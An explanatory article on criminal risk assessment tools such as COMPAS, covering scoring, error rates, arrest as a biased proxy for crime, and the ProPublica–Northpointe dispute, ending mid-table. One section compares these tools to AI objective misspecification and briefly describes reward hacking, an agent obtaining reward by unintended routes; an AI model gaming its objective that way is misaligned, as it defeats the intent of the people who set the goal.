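# How criminal risk assessment tools have been corrected after deployment, and what this teaches about more capable AI systems

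## What does a criminal risk assessment tool do, and where can its objective go wrong?

A criminal risk assessment tool is a scoring rule that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely a later event is, such as a new arrest, a return to prison or a missed court date. Parole boards in the United States were already consulting forecasts of behaviour in the 1920s. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020), a review of the choices that go into such tools, puts the number now in use worldwide at more than 200.

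In the United States, risk assessment tools are used at nearly every stage of a criminal case. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's map, *Risk Assessment Landscape*, covers six decision points: pretrial release, jail, prison, discretionary release, parole and probation. Some judges also see a score at sentencing. Before trial, the score informs the decision to release or detain a person. After conviction, it mostly affects how closely officers supervise the person and which programmes the person attends. The Public Safety Assessment, a nine-item pretrial tool, had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts by December 2025, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff completed 9,420 assessments with the Offender Assessment System (OASys) in one week of January 2025, according to Statewatch's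 *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*. Police forces also have their own tools. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) describes HART, which Durham Constabulary in northern England used between 2018 and 2021 to sort people into low, moderate and high risk.

Most of these tools just add up a few numbers, though people often call them AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on courts, found that most tools in use rely on older statistical techniques. The only working example of advanced machine learning the review could identify was at the Pennsylvania parole board. HART, which Durham no longer uses, also relied on advanced machine learning.

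### Building a tool and scoring a person

Designers begin with past cases. For MnSTARR, a Minnesota prison system tool whose construction Greene and colleagues retrace, the criminologist Grant Duwe used the records of 11,375 men who left prison between 2003 and 2006. He then chose an outcome variable, the recorded event that a tool predicts, which for MnSTARR was a new conviction within four years of release. From more than 100 candidates, he kept eight items, the facts that the tool scores, including total felony convictions and earlier failures under supervision. In a tool of this kind, each item gets a weight that reflects how strongly it was associated with the outcome in the past cases, and the weighted answers add up to a total. Cut points are the scores that divide these totals into risk categories. MnSTARR has four categories, and staff use the result to decide how closely to supervise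 a man after release. The rule or table that turns a category into a recommendation is the decision framework.

A risk assessment tool can be simple. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's tool, as described in the March 2026 version of its *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment*, starts everyone with 25 points and subtracts points for eight factors. A bench warrant in the past year (a judge's order to bring in someone who missed court) takes off six points, having no address five, an open case three and having no phone three. Of every 100 people released with the full 25 points, 96 came to all their hearings. Someone with no criminal record but no address or phone has 17 points, and of every 100 people released with that score, 72 came to all their hearings.

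An invented tool with five items shows the whole path from answers to recommendation. Owen is 23 and awaits trial for theft.

| Item | Scoring | Owen's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 25: 2; 25 to 39: 1; 40 or over: 0 | 23 | 2 |
| Convictions in the past five years | three or more: 2; one or two: 1; none: 0 | two | 1 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | yes: 2; no: 0 | yes | 2 |
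| Another case open | yes: 1; no: 0 | no | 0 |
| In work | no: 1; yes: 0 | no | 1 |
| **Total** | 0 to 8 | | **6** |

The county counts scores of 0 to 2 as low risk, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 to 8 as high. Its decision framework recommends plain release for low-risk defendants, release with weekly reporting for moderate-risk defendants and a detention hearing for high-risk defendants. Owen scored 6, so he faces a detention hearing. If the county started the high category at 7, he would go home and report once a week, even though nothing about him had changed.

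Kent and colleagues call risk thresholds "ultimately arbitrary" because two people one point apart carry nearly the same risk. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* says there is little empirical guidance on cut points and advises agencies to consider how many high-risk people they have the resources to manage. If Owen's county follows that advice, his category could depend partly on how many supervision officers it employs.

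### Measuring how well it works

Suppose the county releases 1,000 people whatever their score, waits a year and counts how many of them the police arrest again.

| Category | People | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Share arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–2) | 400 | 60 | 340 | 15% |
| Moderate (3–5) | 400 | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| High (6–8) | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

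The base rate, the share of a group to whom the predicted event happens, is 30%. If the tool flags only the high category, its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people to whom the event then happens, which is 60% (120 of 200). The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those to whom the event does not happen, which is 11% (80 of 700). The false negative rate is the share of people missed among those to whom it does happen, which is 60% (180 of 300). The 80 people who were flagged but not arrested make up 40% of everyone flagged and 11% of everyone not arrested, so two accurate descriptions of the same tool can give very different impressions of its errors.

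If the county also flags the moderate category, the false negative rate falls to 20%, but the false positive rate rises to 51% and the positive predictive value drops to 40%. Moving the cut point on a given tool trades one kind of error for the other, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as a question of values that data cannot settle. According to Kent and colleagues, Durham's designers openly chose to accept more false positives from HART, which they called "cautious errors", to limit the "dangerous errors" of rating a high-risk person as low.

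A tool is calibrated if the event it predicts occurs at the same rate among people with the same score, whatever group they belong to. Suppose the high category contains 120 men and 80 women. If police rearrest 72 of the men and 48 of the women, the rate is 60% for both and the category is calibrated. If they rearrest 88 men and 32 women, the rate is 73% for men and 40% for women. This is called differential prediction, and a judge who reads "high risk" the same way for everyone will overestimate the women's risk. Kent and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Melissa Hamilton found an error of this kind in COMPAS, a commercial American tool. When groups have different base rates, a calibrated tool will generally have unequal false positive or false negative rates. This conflict between calibration and equal error rates became the centre of the public dispute over COMPAS.

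The last measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on a cut point. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs. If the three categories are used as the score, the person arrested again is in the higher category in 115,200 pairs and the two tie in 63,600, so the AUC is (115,200 + 63,600 / 2) / 210,000 = 0.70. Real tools do about as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73 from a systematic review of six pretrial tools.

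An AUC of 0.70 does not show whether the tool predicts the right thing, because the only outcome used to calculate it is recorded arrest. If 120 people in the low category, 120 in the moderate one and 60 in the high one actually committed an offence that year, the offending rate would be 30% in each category. The tool would then have an AUC of 0.70 for arrest but 0.50 for offending, and no test against arrest records would reveal the difference.

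The example is extreme, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows how a milder version can arise. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel simulated people whose arrests depended both on their behaviour and on how heavily police patrolled their neighbourhood, then compared a model that used only past arrests with one that also used neighbourhood. The larger model always predicted new arrests better, but it predicted behaviour worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. In that case, a designer who chose the model that better predicted arrests would choose the wrong one.

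### Seven layers at which an objective can be wrong

A misspecified objective is a target, item definition, threshold or decision rule that departs from the tool's purpose. *Layers of Bias* (Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues, 2019) sorts the problems of these tools by layer, with disputes over fairness inside the model on one level and biased data beneath it. The list below instead follows the order in which people make choices about a tool, and all its examples are invented.

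| Layer | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A probation office wants to know whom its job training would help, and orders a tool that ranks people by their risk of arrest. |
| Outcome variable | A tool for spotting future violence predicts any new arrest, including arrests for unpaid train fares. |
| Follow-up period | A judge has to decide about the eight weeks before trial, and the tool predicts arrest over three years. |
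| Item definitions | "Earlier offences" counts every charge on a police report, so one fight outside a bar adds four. |
| Cut points | An agency draws the line for "high risk" so that a fifth of its cases fall above it. Ten years later half of them do, and the line has not moved. |
| Decision framework | The table recommends detention for everyone likely to miss a hearing, including people who only need a lift to court. |
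| Use | A prison builds a score to hand out places in drug treatment, and the parole board starts to read it as a reason to refuse release. |

A tool often has to serve more than one purpose, which makes it harder to define what the tool should achieve. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of child welfare screening, where staff want to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A tool built for only one of those aims can do worse on the two together than its test results suggest.

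The meaning of a risk score depends on the outcome it predicts and the length of the follow-up period. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021), police arrested 62% of the released prisoners within three years and 71% within five, while 46% returned to prison within five. The prison figure covers fewer states, and under the definitions in the Bureau's *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*, it can include people who breached parole or probation conditions but received no new sentence. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that courts in Catalonia move slowly, so some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. A longer follow-up period alone can nearly triple the base rate. Greene and colleagues cite a test of a violence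 tool in which 15% of people had committed a new violent crime after 3.5 years, 31% after six and 43% after ten, and the tool's performance measures varied considerably with the definition. Any of these definitions might suit some decision, but a judge who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell which one the tool used.

The items in a risk assessment depend on choices about how to record them. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency counts several warrants from the same day as one and ignores criminal history from outside New York State. A different rule on either point would give some people a different score. Pennsylvania's prison system asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem but, as Greene and colleagues note, did not define "problem".

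Two counties can use the same tool but treat the same score differently, because the decision framework is usually developed locally. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* invites local policy teams to revise its example framework to fit their procedures. Frequent departures from the framework by staff are a warning sign that it is a bad one. The Bureau of Justice Assistance treats a high rate of these overrides as evidence that practitioners disagree with the framework.

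A tool can end up being used for something it wasn't designed to do, without anyone deciding that it should. British police fill in a questionnaire called DASH in domestic abuse cases. Its developers designed it to structure a conversation between officer and victim, not to make forecasts. But Kent and colleagues point out that the resulting grade now determines who gets specialist help, and people graded standard or medium typically get little or none. One study they cite found that officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance.

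An error's layer also affects who can find it. Revalidation, which means testing a tool already in use on newer cases, compares the tool's scores with the outcome variable. It can reveal an outdated weight or a category whose event rate has shifted, but not a wrong outcome variable, because the test treats that variable as correct.

### The same problem in AI research

AI researchers call an objective misspecified when the goal they give a system differs from the one they intend. In the usual formal version, set out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a reward function r* represents the designer's preferences. Because those preferences are hard to write down, the system optimises a proxy, r̂, that only approximates r*. A capable system can then do harm by optimising the proxy successfully. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an agent finding an unintended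 way to obtain reward, often by optimising the objective exactly as specified. Risk assessment tools are less prone to this, because their designers fit the weights to old records and the tool takes no actions of its own to raise its score. Their problem is ordinary misspecification, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), following earlier work by Joar Skalse and colleagues, distinguishes from reward hacking.

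These tools are useful as evidence partly because they are simple. Anyone can recompute a sum of eight items by hand and see which item or cut point produced a result. OASys has run since 2001 and RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, since 2009, long enough for thousands of outcomes to show where the forecasts were wrong. Defendants, journalists and auditors have argued about the tools in public, and agencies have issued revised versions that researchers can compare with the old ones. Singh and Castillo liken recidivism prediction to a "model organism", a species that biologists choose for close study. But the record has gaps. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, publishes little about how it computes a score, and Kent and colleagues found no evidence that anyone independent of its developers had evaluated OASys.

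## How well do arrests and missed hearings stand in for crime and flight?

Judges want to know whether a person will commit a crime or flee before trial. Police and court files record arrests and missed hearings instead, so designers use those as proxies. Revalidation checks a tool's predictions against the same proxies, so it can't show how well they track crime and flight. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, and it is patchy.

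### Arrest as a product of two chances

Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the police can arrest a person for a new offence only if the person commits one. The chance of arrest is therefore the chance of offending times the chance that an offence leads to arrest:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups offend within a year of release. Police arrest 50% of those who offend in the first group and 75% in the second, where more officers patrol. They therefore rearrest 20% of the first group (0.40 × 0.50) and 30% of the second (0.40 × 0.75). A tool perfectly calibrated to rearrest would rate the second group 1.5 times as risky, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

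An agency that revalidates this tool will find nothing wrong, since the arrest rates in its files match the predicted 20% and 30%. Collecting more cases would not help, because each file records only whether an arrest happened, and many combinations of offending and policing produce the same arrests.

| | Group 1 offends | Offences leading to arrest | Group 1 rearrested | Group 2 offends | Offences leading to arrest | Group 2 rearrested |
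|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Equal policing | 40% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Group 1 offends more | 80% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 75% | 30% |

In the last row, the group with fewer arrests offends twice as often as the other. A tool's calibration, AUC and error rates could be the same in all three rows. The files show only that at least 20% of the first group and 30% of the second offended. To learn more, a researcher needs outside information about how offences lead to arrests.

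The researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach trace many discriminatory results of AI systems to this kind of mismatch between a concept nobody can observe and the quantity used to measure it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes their criticism that COMPAS, by treating arrests as a reasonable proxy for crimes, fails to account for false arrests and for crimes that never lead to an arrest.

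Even without outside information, a researcher can calculate how large a policing gap would have to be to overturn a finding. Suppose people with the same score have a rearrest rate of 30% in one group and 27% in another, which looks like differential prediction. If offences lead to arrest 50% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, both groups offend at the same rate, 60%. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops this approach and finds, in an example from a sentencing commission, that a small gap in the chance of arrest could explain all of the observed miscalibration. The method makes few assumptions about who gets caught, so it gives a wide range of possible answers.

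### How closely arrests follow violent crime

Many researchers treat arrests for violence as the safest proxy for crime because the police have less discretion over whether to make them. The racial makeup of people arrested for violence also roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in a national survey, though a match on average can hide large differences between places and types of crime.

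In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) looked for those differences in nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated what share ended in an arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
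|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

The police arrested White offenders more often than Black offenders for robbery and assault. There was little difference for murder and rape once the researchers compared people within the same state.

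Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a White one. Detroit has the same effect on the figures for Michigan.

Fogliato and colleagues then adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, such as whether a weapon was used and whether the victim and offender knew each other. The racial difference nearly vanished for assaults, but for robbery the odds of arrest remained about 27% higher for White offenders. The estimates also depended on which incidents were included, and for simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, White offenders were less likely to be arrested. The researchers therefore do not treat any single figure as the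 effect of race. They suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate with them. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

The study also covers only crimes the police know about. Victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If half of those led to an arrest, four in five violent crimes would not lead to one.

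A tool built on arrests from all of Tennessee would underestimate the risk of people in Memphis relative to people in Nashville who behave the same way. It would also underestimate the risk of people likely to commit rape, because so few rapes lead to arrest. If each offence leads to arrest with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one arrest after n offences is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The difference between the cities is then smaller for frequent offenders than for occasional ones. For simple assault, the chance of at least one arrest is 26% in Memphis and 54% in Nashville after one offence, and 78% and 98% after five.

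For drug offences, by contrast, arrest data overstate Black people's share of offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. A tool that predicts any new arrest combines these errors, so its overall bias depends partly on which crimes account for most local arrests.

### Charges that do not hold up in court

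Police also affect scores through the charges they choose when they take someone to jail. A pretrial tool may use those charges before a prosecutor has reviewed them. In San Francisco, prosecutors had about 48 hours to decide on charges, but the Public Safety Assessment had to be ready within 24 so that low-risk people could go home quickly.

Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, measured how much charges that did not end in a conviction affected the tool's recommendations. They matched 1,916 assessments of the city public defender's clients, from a pilot in 2016 and 2017, to court records. They rebuilt the tool's rules in code, which reproduced the original recommendation in 97.4% of cases, and ran it again with only the charges that ended in a conviction. Among people whose cases had finished, 27% would have received a less restrictive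 recommendation.

The charges affected the violence flag and the decision framework, which automatically advised against release for certain charges, but not the two six-point scores for missing court and for a new arrest. Booking charges triggered the framework's rule for 29% of people, while conviction charges would have triggered it for 9%. Charges that did not lead to conviction triggered the rule for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, yet they raised the final recommendation about equally often in both groups. This is because Black defendants were more often at or near the most restrictive level already, so an extra charge was less likely to raise their recommendation. If a county made its framework more lenient, these charges could therefore start to raise recommendations more often for Black defendants than for others.

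An acquittal does not prove innocence, and the sample comes from one city. But the recommendation clearly depended on the charge officers chose, and according to Lum and colleagues, they chose it with almost no oversight. Lum and colleagues point out that an officer who wanted someone kept in jail could get that recommendation by choosing a heavier charge.

### People who stay in jail

When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision, which the tool informs, also determines whose outcomes appear in the data.

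Suppose 100 people score high, and a judge releases 40 and detains 60, partly because of facts the tool does not score, such as a threat to a witness. The police arrest 12 of the 40, so the recorded arrest rate is 30%. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% (none of the other 60 arrested) to 72% (all of them arrested). If judges are good at spotting danger, the recorded rate is too low for the high-scoring group as a whole. If they mostly detain people who cannot afford bail, the recorded rate could be only slightly too low, or even too high.

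Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the widely used COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, leave out people who stayed in jail, although such a tool is meant to assess everyone. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from released people with similar records, but that works only if the records contain whatever led the judge to treat the two groups differently.

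### Missed hearings and flight

Courts often call any chance that a defendant will miss a hearing "flight risk." *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018) divides the people who miss hearings into three groups. Some leave the area to escape the case, which Gouldin calls true flight. Local absconders stay nearby but deliberately and persistently avoid the court. The rest are people the court could bring back cheaply, such as those who forgot the date, had no childcare or could not miss work. Gouldin calls their absences low-cost nonappearances.

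The available figures suggest that flight accounts for a small share of missed hearings. Of felony defendants released before trial in 2009, 83% came to every hearing, 13% missed at least one but returned within a year, and 3% were still missing after a year. At those rates, if a tool flagged 100 people and 40 of them missed a hearing, about seven would still be missing a year later, and some of those might never have left town.

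Missed hearings were rarest among people charged with murder (5%) and most common among people charged with stealing vehicles (28%). If missed hearings mostly reflected flight, people facing the longest sentences would probably miss the most. But selective labels weaken this comparison, because judges presumably release only the murder defendants they trust most.

Reminder calls offer more direct evidence that some missed hearings are not flight. In one programme that Gouldin describes, 25% of people who got no reminder missed court, compared with 21% of those who got an answering machine message and 6% of those who spoke to the caller. People who pick up the phone may already be more organised, so the calls probably helped less than the 6% figure suggests. Even so, a phone call is unlikely to stop someone who has decided to flee.

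Courts also differ in how they record missed hearings. Some log a failure to appear as soon as a defendant is absent, while others first call the family and log it only if a judge issues a warrant. Pretrial tools count earlier recorded failures to appear, so people from two counties can get different scores for the same behaviour.

Gouldin suggests two reasons why developers keep the broad category of missed hearings: attendance data are easy to get, and missed hearings are easier to predict than flight, which is rare. But the people most likely to flee can differ from those most likely to miss a hearing, because fleeing usually takes money, while poverty makes it harder to get to court. New York City's tool, which predicts only court appearance, takes off points for having no phone or address, so a rich defendant with a house abroad loses no points on either item.

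The remedies also differ. A court might take a passport from someone likely to flee and text a reminder to someone likely to forget, but a judge cannot tell from a single score for missed hearings which to do. According to *Keeping Up Appearances* (Gouldin, 2024), bail reform and the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic have led scholars and legislators to reconsider their assumptions about court appearance.

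### Reconviction and return to prison

An agency that distrusts arrests could predict convictions instead, as the US government plans to do for its federal prison tool. This removes many wrongful arrests and weak charges. It does nothing about crimes that never led to an arrest, and it adds a third term to the model:

P(reconviction) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence) × P(conviction | arrest)

Whether that helps depends on how the courts treat each group. The two groups both offend at 40% but have rearrest rates of 20% and 30%.

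| Arrests leading to conviction (group 1, group 2) | Group 1 reconvicted | Group 2 reconvicted | Group 2 relative to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 12% | 18% | 1.5 times |
| 60%, 40% | 12% | 12% | equal |
| 50%, 70% | 10% | 21% | 2.1 times |

Reconviction corrects the distortion only if the courts happen to offset what the police did, as in the middle row. The pattern in the last row could arise if the second group spends more time in jail before trial. Lum and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrial detention led people to plead guilty when they would otherwise have avoided conviction. They add that plea bargaining often starts from the charges the police first chose. A tool that recommends detention could therefore help cause a conviction, which would count as a correct prediction when the tool is later revalidated.

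Convictions also reflect what prosecutors decide to pursue. If a prosecutor lets someone charged with robbery plead guilty to theft, the data for a tool that predicts violence will show no violent offence. When cases take a year and the follow-up period is two years, an offence in month 18 won't lead to a conviction until after the period ends, so the person is counted as not having reoffended. People can also be wrongly counted as reoffending, as with the Catalan prisoners who returned to prison for older crimes.

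Return to prison depends even more on official decisions, since officials can send people back for breaching parole conditions. If a high score leads to closer supervision, officers will probably notice more breaches, and the score will look more accurate than it is.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying victims or offenders directly. But Fogliato and colleagues note that self-reports of offending come mainly from young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, so they are a weak basis for correcting a tool used on adults elsewhere.

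### Does fairness cost accuracy when the outcome is biased?

A fairness constraint is a rule that limits how differently a model may treat two groups. Critics argue that such rules make predictions worse, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this argument confuses the outcome variable, such as arrest, with the crime it stands for.

They used the Broward County data to train a series of models under a rule that pushed the models to rate equal shares of Black and non-Black people as low risk. In the model held most strictly to this rule, accuracy at predicting the outcome variable fell by 31% for Black people and 5% for everyone else. But they argue that the outcome variable is based on rearrest and that arrests are racially biased. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have been accuracy at predicting police behaviour, and a model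 that predicts rearrest less well does not necessarily predict crime less well.

The first row of the arrest table shows how they could be right. Both groups offend at 40%, but an unconstrained tool rates their average risk at 20% and 30%. Constraining the tool to give both groups the same average risk makes it worse at predicting arrest but better at predicting crime.

The main objection is that nobody knows whether that row describes the real world. If the second row is true, the second group offends at 60%, and the same constraint hides a real difference. If offences lead to arrest 50% of the time in one group and 60% in the other, the groups offend at 40% and 50%, and the constraint overcorrects. All of these cases produce the same arrest records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede in a footnote that "reliable quantitative data on who commits crimes does not exist". They use this against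 critics who assume that groups offend at different rates, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that a constraint moves predictions closer to the truth.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain for violent crime, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say is the real target. They cite a review of many studies in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones, but the FBI data show lower arrest rates for Black offenders in robbery and assault. Both findings can be true, because the review concerns what officers do with a suspect and the FBI data concern how many reported crimes end in an arrest. But adjusting a tool for the pattern in the FBI data would raise the estimated risk of Black defendants relative to White ones.

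The objection still allows the narrower claim that a loss of accuracy in predicting arrest does not by itself show a loss of public safety. The paper also relies on work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that many different models usually predict an outcome equally well, so a less discriminatory model may exist that is just as accurate. That argument does not depend on knowing the true offending rates, and an agency could test it on its own records.

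### Testing whether a tool predicts something else

Coston asks whether a tool predicts its stated outcome better than it predicts something it should not. COMPAS scores depend heavily on age, so they may mostly identify young people.

The test rescales the scores to predict rearrest within two years, and separately to predict whether the person is under 25. It then compares the errors of the two predictions for each person. The starting assumption is that the tool predicts youth at least as well as rearrest, and the tool passes only if the data give strong evidence against this. COMPAS did not pass for age (p ≈ 1). It also narrowly failed when the test used race instead of age, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The AUCs alone would have been hard to interpret, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

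Coston calls these results inconclusive. The test limits the chance of passing a bad tool but not the chance of failing a good one. The result for age calls for extra caution because rare events are easier to predict with a small average error. If 20% of people are under 25, giving everyone a 20% chance produces an average squared error of 0.16. If half of the people are rearrested, giving everyone a 50% chance produces 0.25, even though both guesses are the same for everyone. Rescaling the scores does not remove this difference. In the COMPAS data, 68% of the highest-scoring quarter were rearrested and only 31% were under 25, so age may have had the smaller average error just because being under 25 was rarer.

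Even a pass would not show that rearrest is a good measure of crime.

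## What did the COMPAS dispute establish, and did it change the tool?

The best-known dispute over a risk assessment tool was about whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Both sides accepted rearrest as the outcome variable, and each could support its answer with figures from the same records. Researchers then proved that the two sides' measures of fairness almost always conflict. The dispute's effect on the tool is much harder to establish.

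### ProPublica's study of Broward County

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, asked the federal sentencing commission to study whether risk scores were adding bias to the courts. The commission did not start a study, so the news organisation ProPublica did its own. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

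ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* draws on the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, which the reporters obtained through a public records request. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the score mainly to decide on release. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases they checked. They counted a person as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. After they removed people with too short a follow-up period, 7,214 remained.

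COMPAS scores each person from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest because Northpointe, the tool's maker, had told users that supervision agencies take more interest in such scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
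| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |

When the reporters counted only the high-risk category, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be in it.

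The reporters also fitted a regression to compare people of the same sex and age band who had the same number of earlier offences, the same level of charge and the same later outcome. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to score medium or high. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no earlier offences and was not rearrested, the published coefficients give about an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he was white and 26% if he was Black, which matches the 45% figure. The regression included only data the reporters could find in public files, so the remaining gap could come from other COMPAS items and does not show that the formula uses race.

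### Northpointe's reply

Three Northpointe researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied the same year. They objected that ProPublica had grouped defendants by whether they were later rearrested, which a judge cannot know at the time of the decision. A judge sees only a score and needs to know how often people with that score are rearrested. By this standard, the results for Black and white defendants looked similar. Among those who scored medium or high, police rearrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants.

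ProPublica and Northpointe described the same defendants but calculated different error rates. The false positives, people who were flagged but not rearrested, were 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants. ProPublica divided each number by all defendants of the same race who were not rearrested, which gave 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe divided each by all defendants of the same race who were flagged, which gave 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants.

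Other researchers confirmed Northpointe's figures. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, tested whether the same score corresponded to the same rearrest rate for Black and white defendants, and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found COMPAS approximately calibrated. Where rearrest rates still differed, the scores mostly underestimated rearrest for Black defendants relative to white ones. Among people with low scores, police rearrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white ones.

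Some other objections mattered less. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had used different samples for different analyses. ProPublica accepted this in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* but explained that one analysis could adjust for the length of follow-up, while the other needed two full years of records for everyone. Some critics thought a score should have to be at least 8, not 5, to count as a prediction of rearrest. Chouldechova tried that cutoff and still found a large gap in error rates.

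### An error in ProPublica's data

Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by assessment date in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica had collected court records up to 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who had not been rearrested, but they kept 998 who had. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%.

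| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Correct predictions overall | 64% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rate depends only on people who were not rearrested, and the mistake did not affect their data. Of the 998 extra recidivists, 62% scored medium or high, compared with 63% of the others, so the false negative rate barely changed.

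The correction does change how well COMPAS appears to work. ProPublica reported that police rearrested 61% of the people flagged, but the corrected figure is 52%. The correction also weakens Northpointe's defence a little. The racial gap in positive predictive value grows from about four percentage points to six. Northpointe had stressed that COMPAS was about equally accurate for both races, but the gap in overall accuracy grows from three points to more than six. Northpointe's researchers and Flores and colleagues had used ProPublica's files without noticing the problem. So had many computer scientists, who adopted the files as a standard test of fairness methods.

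### Why the measures conflict

The two sides could have disagreed even if neither had made a mistake. Chouldechova showed that the base rate (p), positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are mathematically related for any tool that sorts people into two categories.

Take N people. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

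FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ. For example, if PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, a base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40%, while a base rate of 40% gives 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 27%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
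|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| of these, flagged | 300 | 240 |
| of these, missed | 200 | 160 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 600 |
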